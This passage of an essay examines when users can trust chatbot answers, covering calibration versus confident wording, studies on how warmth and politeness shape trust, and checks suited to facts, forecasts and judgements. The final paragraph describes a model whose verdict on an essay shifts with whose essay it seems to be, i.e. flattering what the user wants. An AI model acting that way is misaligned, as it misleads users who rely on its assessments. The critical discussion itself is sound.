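Users who don't check may go by how confident an answer sounds. DeVilling argues that this misleads them even when the model is calibrated. Suppose a model has 70 per cent confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a user who takes the wording at face value will be misled 15 times.

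DeVilling wants the strength of the wording to match the strength of the evidence. In one illustration, a model states its answer plainly when its confidence is above 90 per cent, adds a qualification when it is between 60 and 80 per cent, and begins by saying that it isn't sure when it is below 60 per cent. Developers could encourage this by training the people who rate answers to mark down unjustified assertions.

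The proposal is sensible, but DeVilling goes too far in claiming that training on human preferences gives a model no incentive to be truthful. Raters sometimes know the right answer, and developers also train models on tasks with automatic tests. The examples of invented facts come from 2024 models. The proposal also assumes that a model can estimate its own confidence well, and a model that assigns high confidence to a common misconception would still state it plainly. One set of confidence cut-offs would not suit every purpose either, since a one in ten chance of error is acceptable for a plain statement in a pub quiz but not for one about the dose of a medicine.

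Experiments with users show that the tone of an answer affects whether people believe it, even when the tone carries no information about accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and could also use fact-checking tools. A warmer chatbot made them more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person, and some always did while others never did. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to seek a second opinion.

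*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found something similar. People were more inclined to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think that offering ways to verify an answer may restore some scepticism. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors on a difficult quiz. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because warmth, conversational style and politeness are different things. None of them is a reason to treat a pleasant manner as a sign of accuracy.

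*What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, an essay in Scientific American, uses the word "epistemia" for the mistake of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth. Fluent writing used to be some evidence of knowledge, because people found it hard to write well about a subject they didn't understand. A language model can write as fluently about a town that doesn't exist as about a real one.

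### What would justify belief in five kinds of answer

A user can believe a theorem that a proof checker has accepted if they have reason to trust the checker and have made sure that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. The model's tone and record then don't matter, even if the model is usually wrong.

When a model states a well-documented fact, such as that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, it inherits the corrections people have made to the text it learned from. Thousands of people have written the fact down, and others would have noticed a mistake. When little depends on the answer, the model's good record on similar questions is enough to justify believing it. The main dangers are that the fact has changed since training, which a search can reveal, and that many sources repeat the same mistake. A second model is a poor check on such a mistake because it probably learned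 from much of the same text.

A model's answer about a little-known person's birthday needs support from a record. Models recall such dates too unreliably for a good overall score to justify trusting the answer, and an exact date is no more likely to be true than a vague one. The user should open the source and check that it gives the date and is about the right person. Two websites that copied the same biography count as one source, since a misprint in the biography would appear on both.

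A forecast can justify only a degree of belief. If a model gives a bill a 70 per cent chance of passing, and its past forecasts for similar bills, made about as far ahead of the vote, were calibrated, the user has reason to be about 70 per cent confident. No check can settle the matter before the vote. About three in ten such bills will fail, and their forecasts will have looked just like those for the bills that pass, so it makes sense to plan for both results.

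An open-ended judgement, such as whether an essay is good enough to submit, has no answer key, so nobody can calculate how often a model gets such judgements right. The user can still check any facts the judgement relies on. They can also apply a version of Nozick's test by changing something that shouldn't matter, for example by showing the model the essay once as their own and once, in a new conversation, as a rival's. If the praise turns to criticism, the model is responding to what the user seems to want, which Reynolds describes as accurately tracking the wrong target. If the verdict stays the same, it has passed only this one test, and the user still has to judge whether the model's reasons are good.
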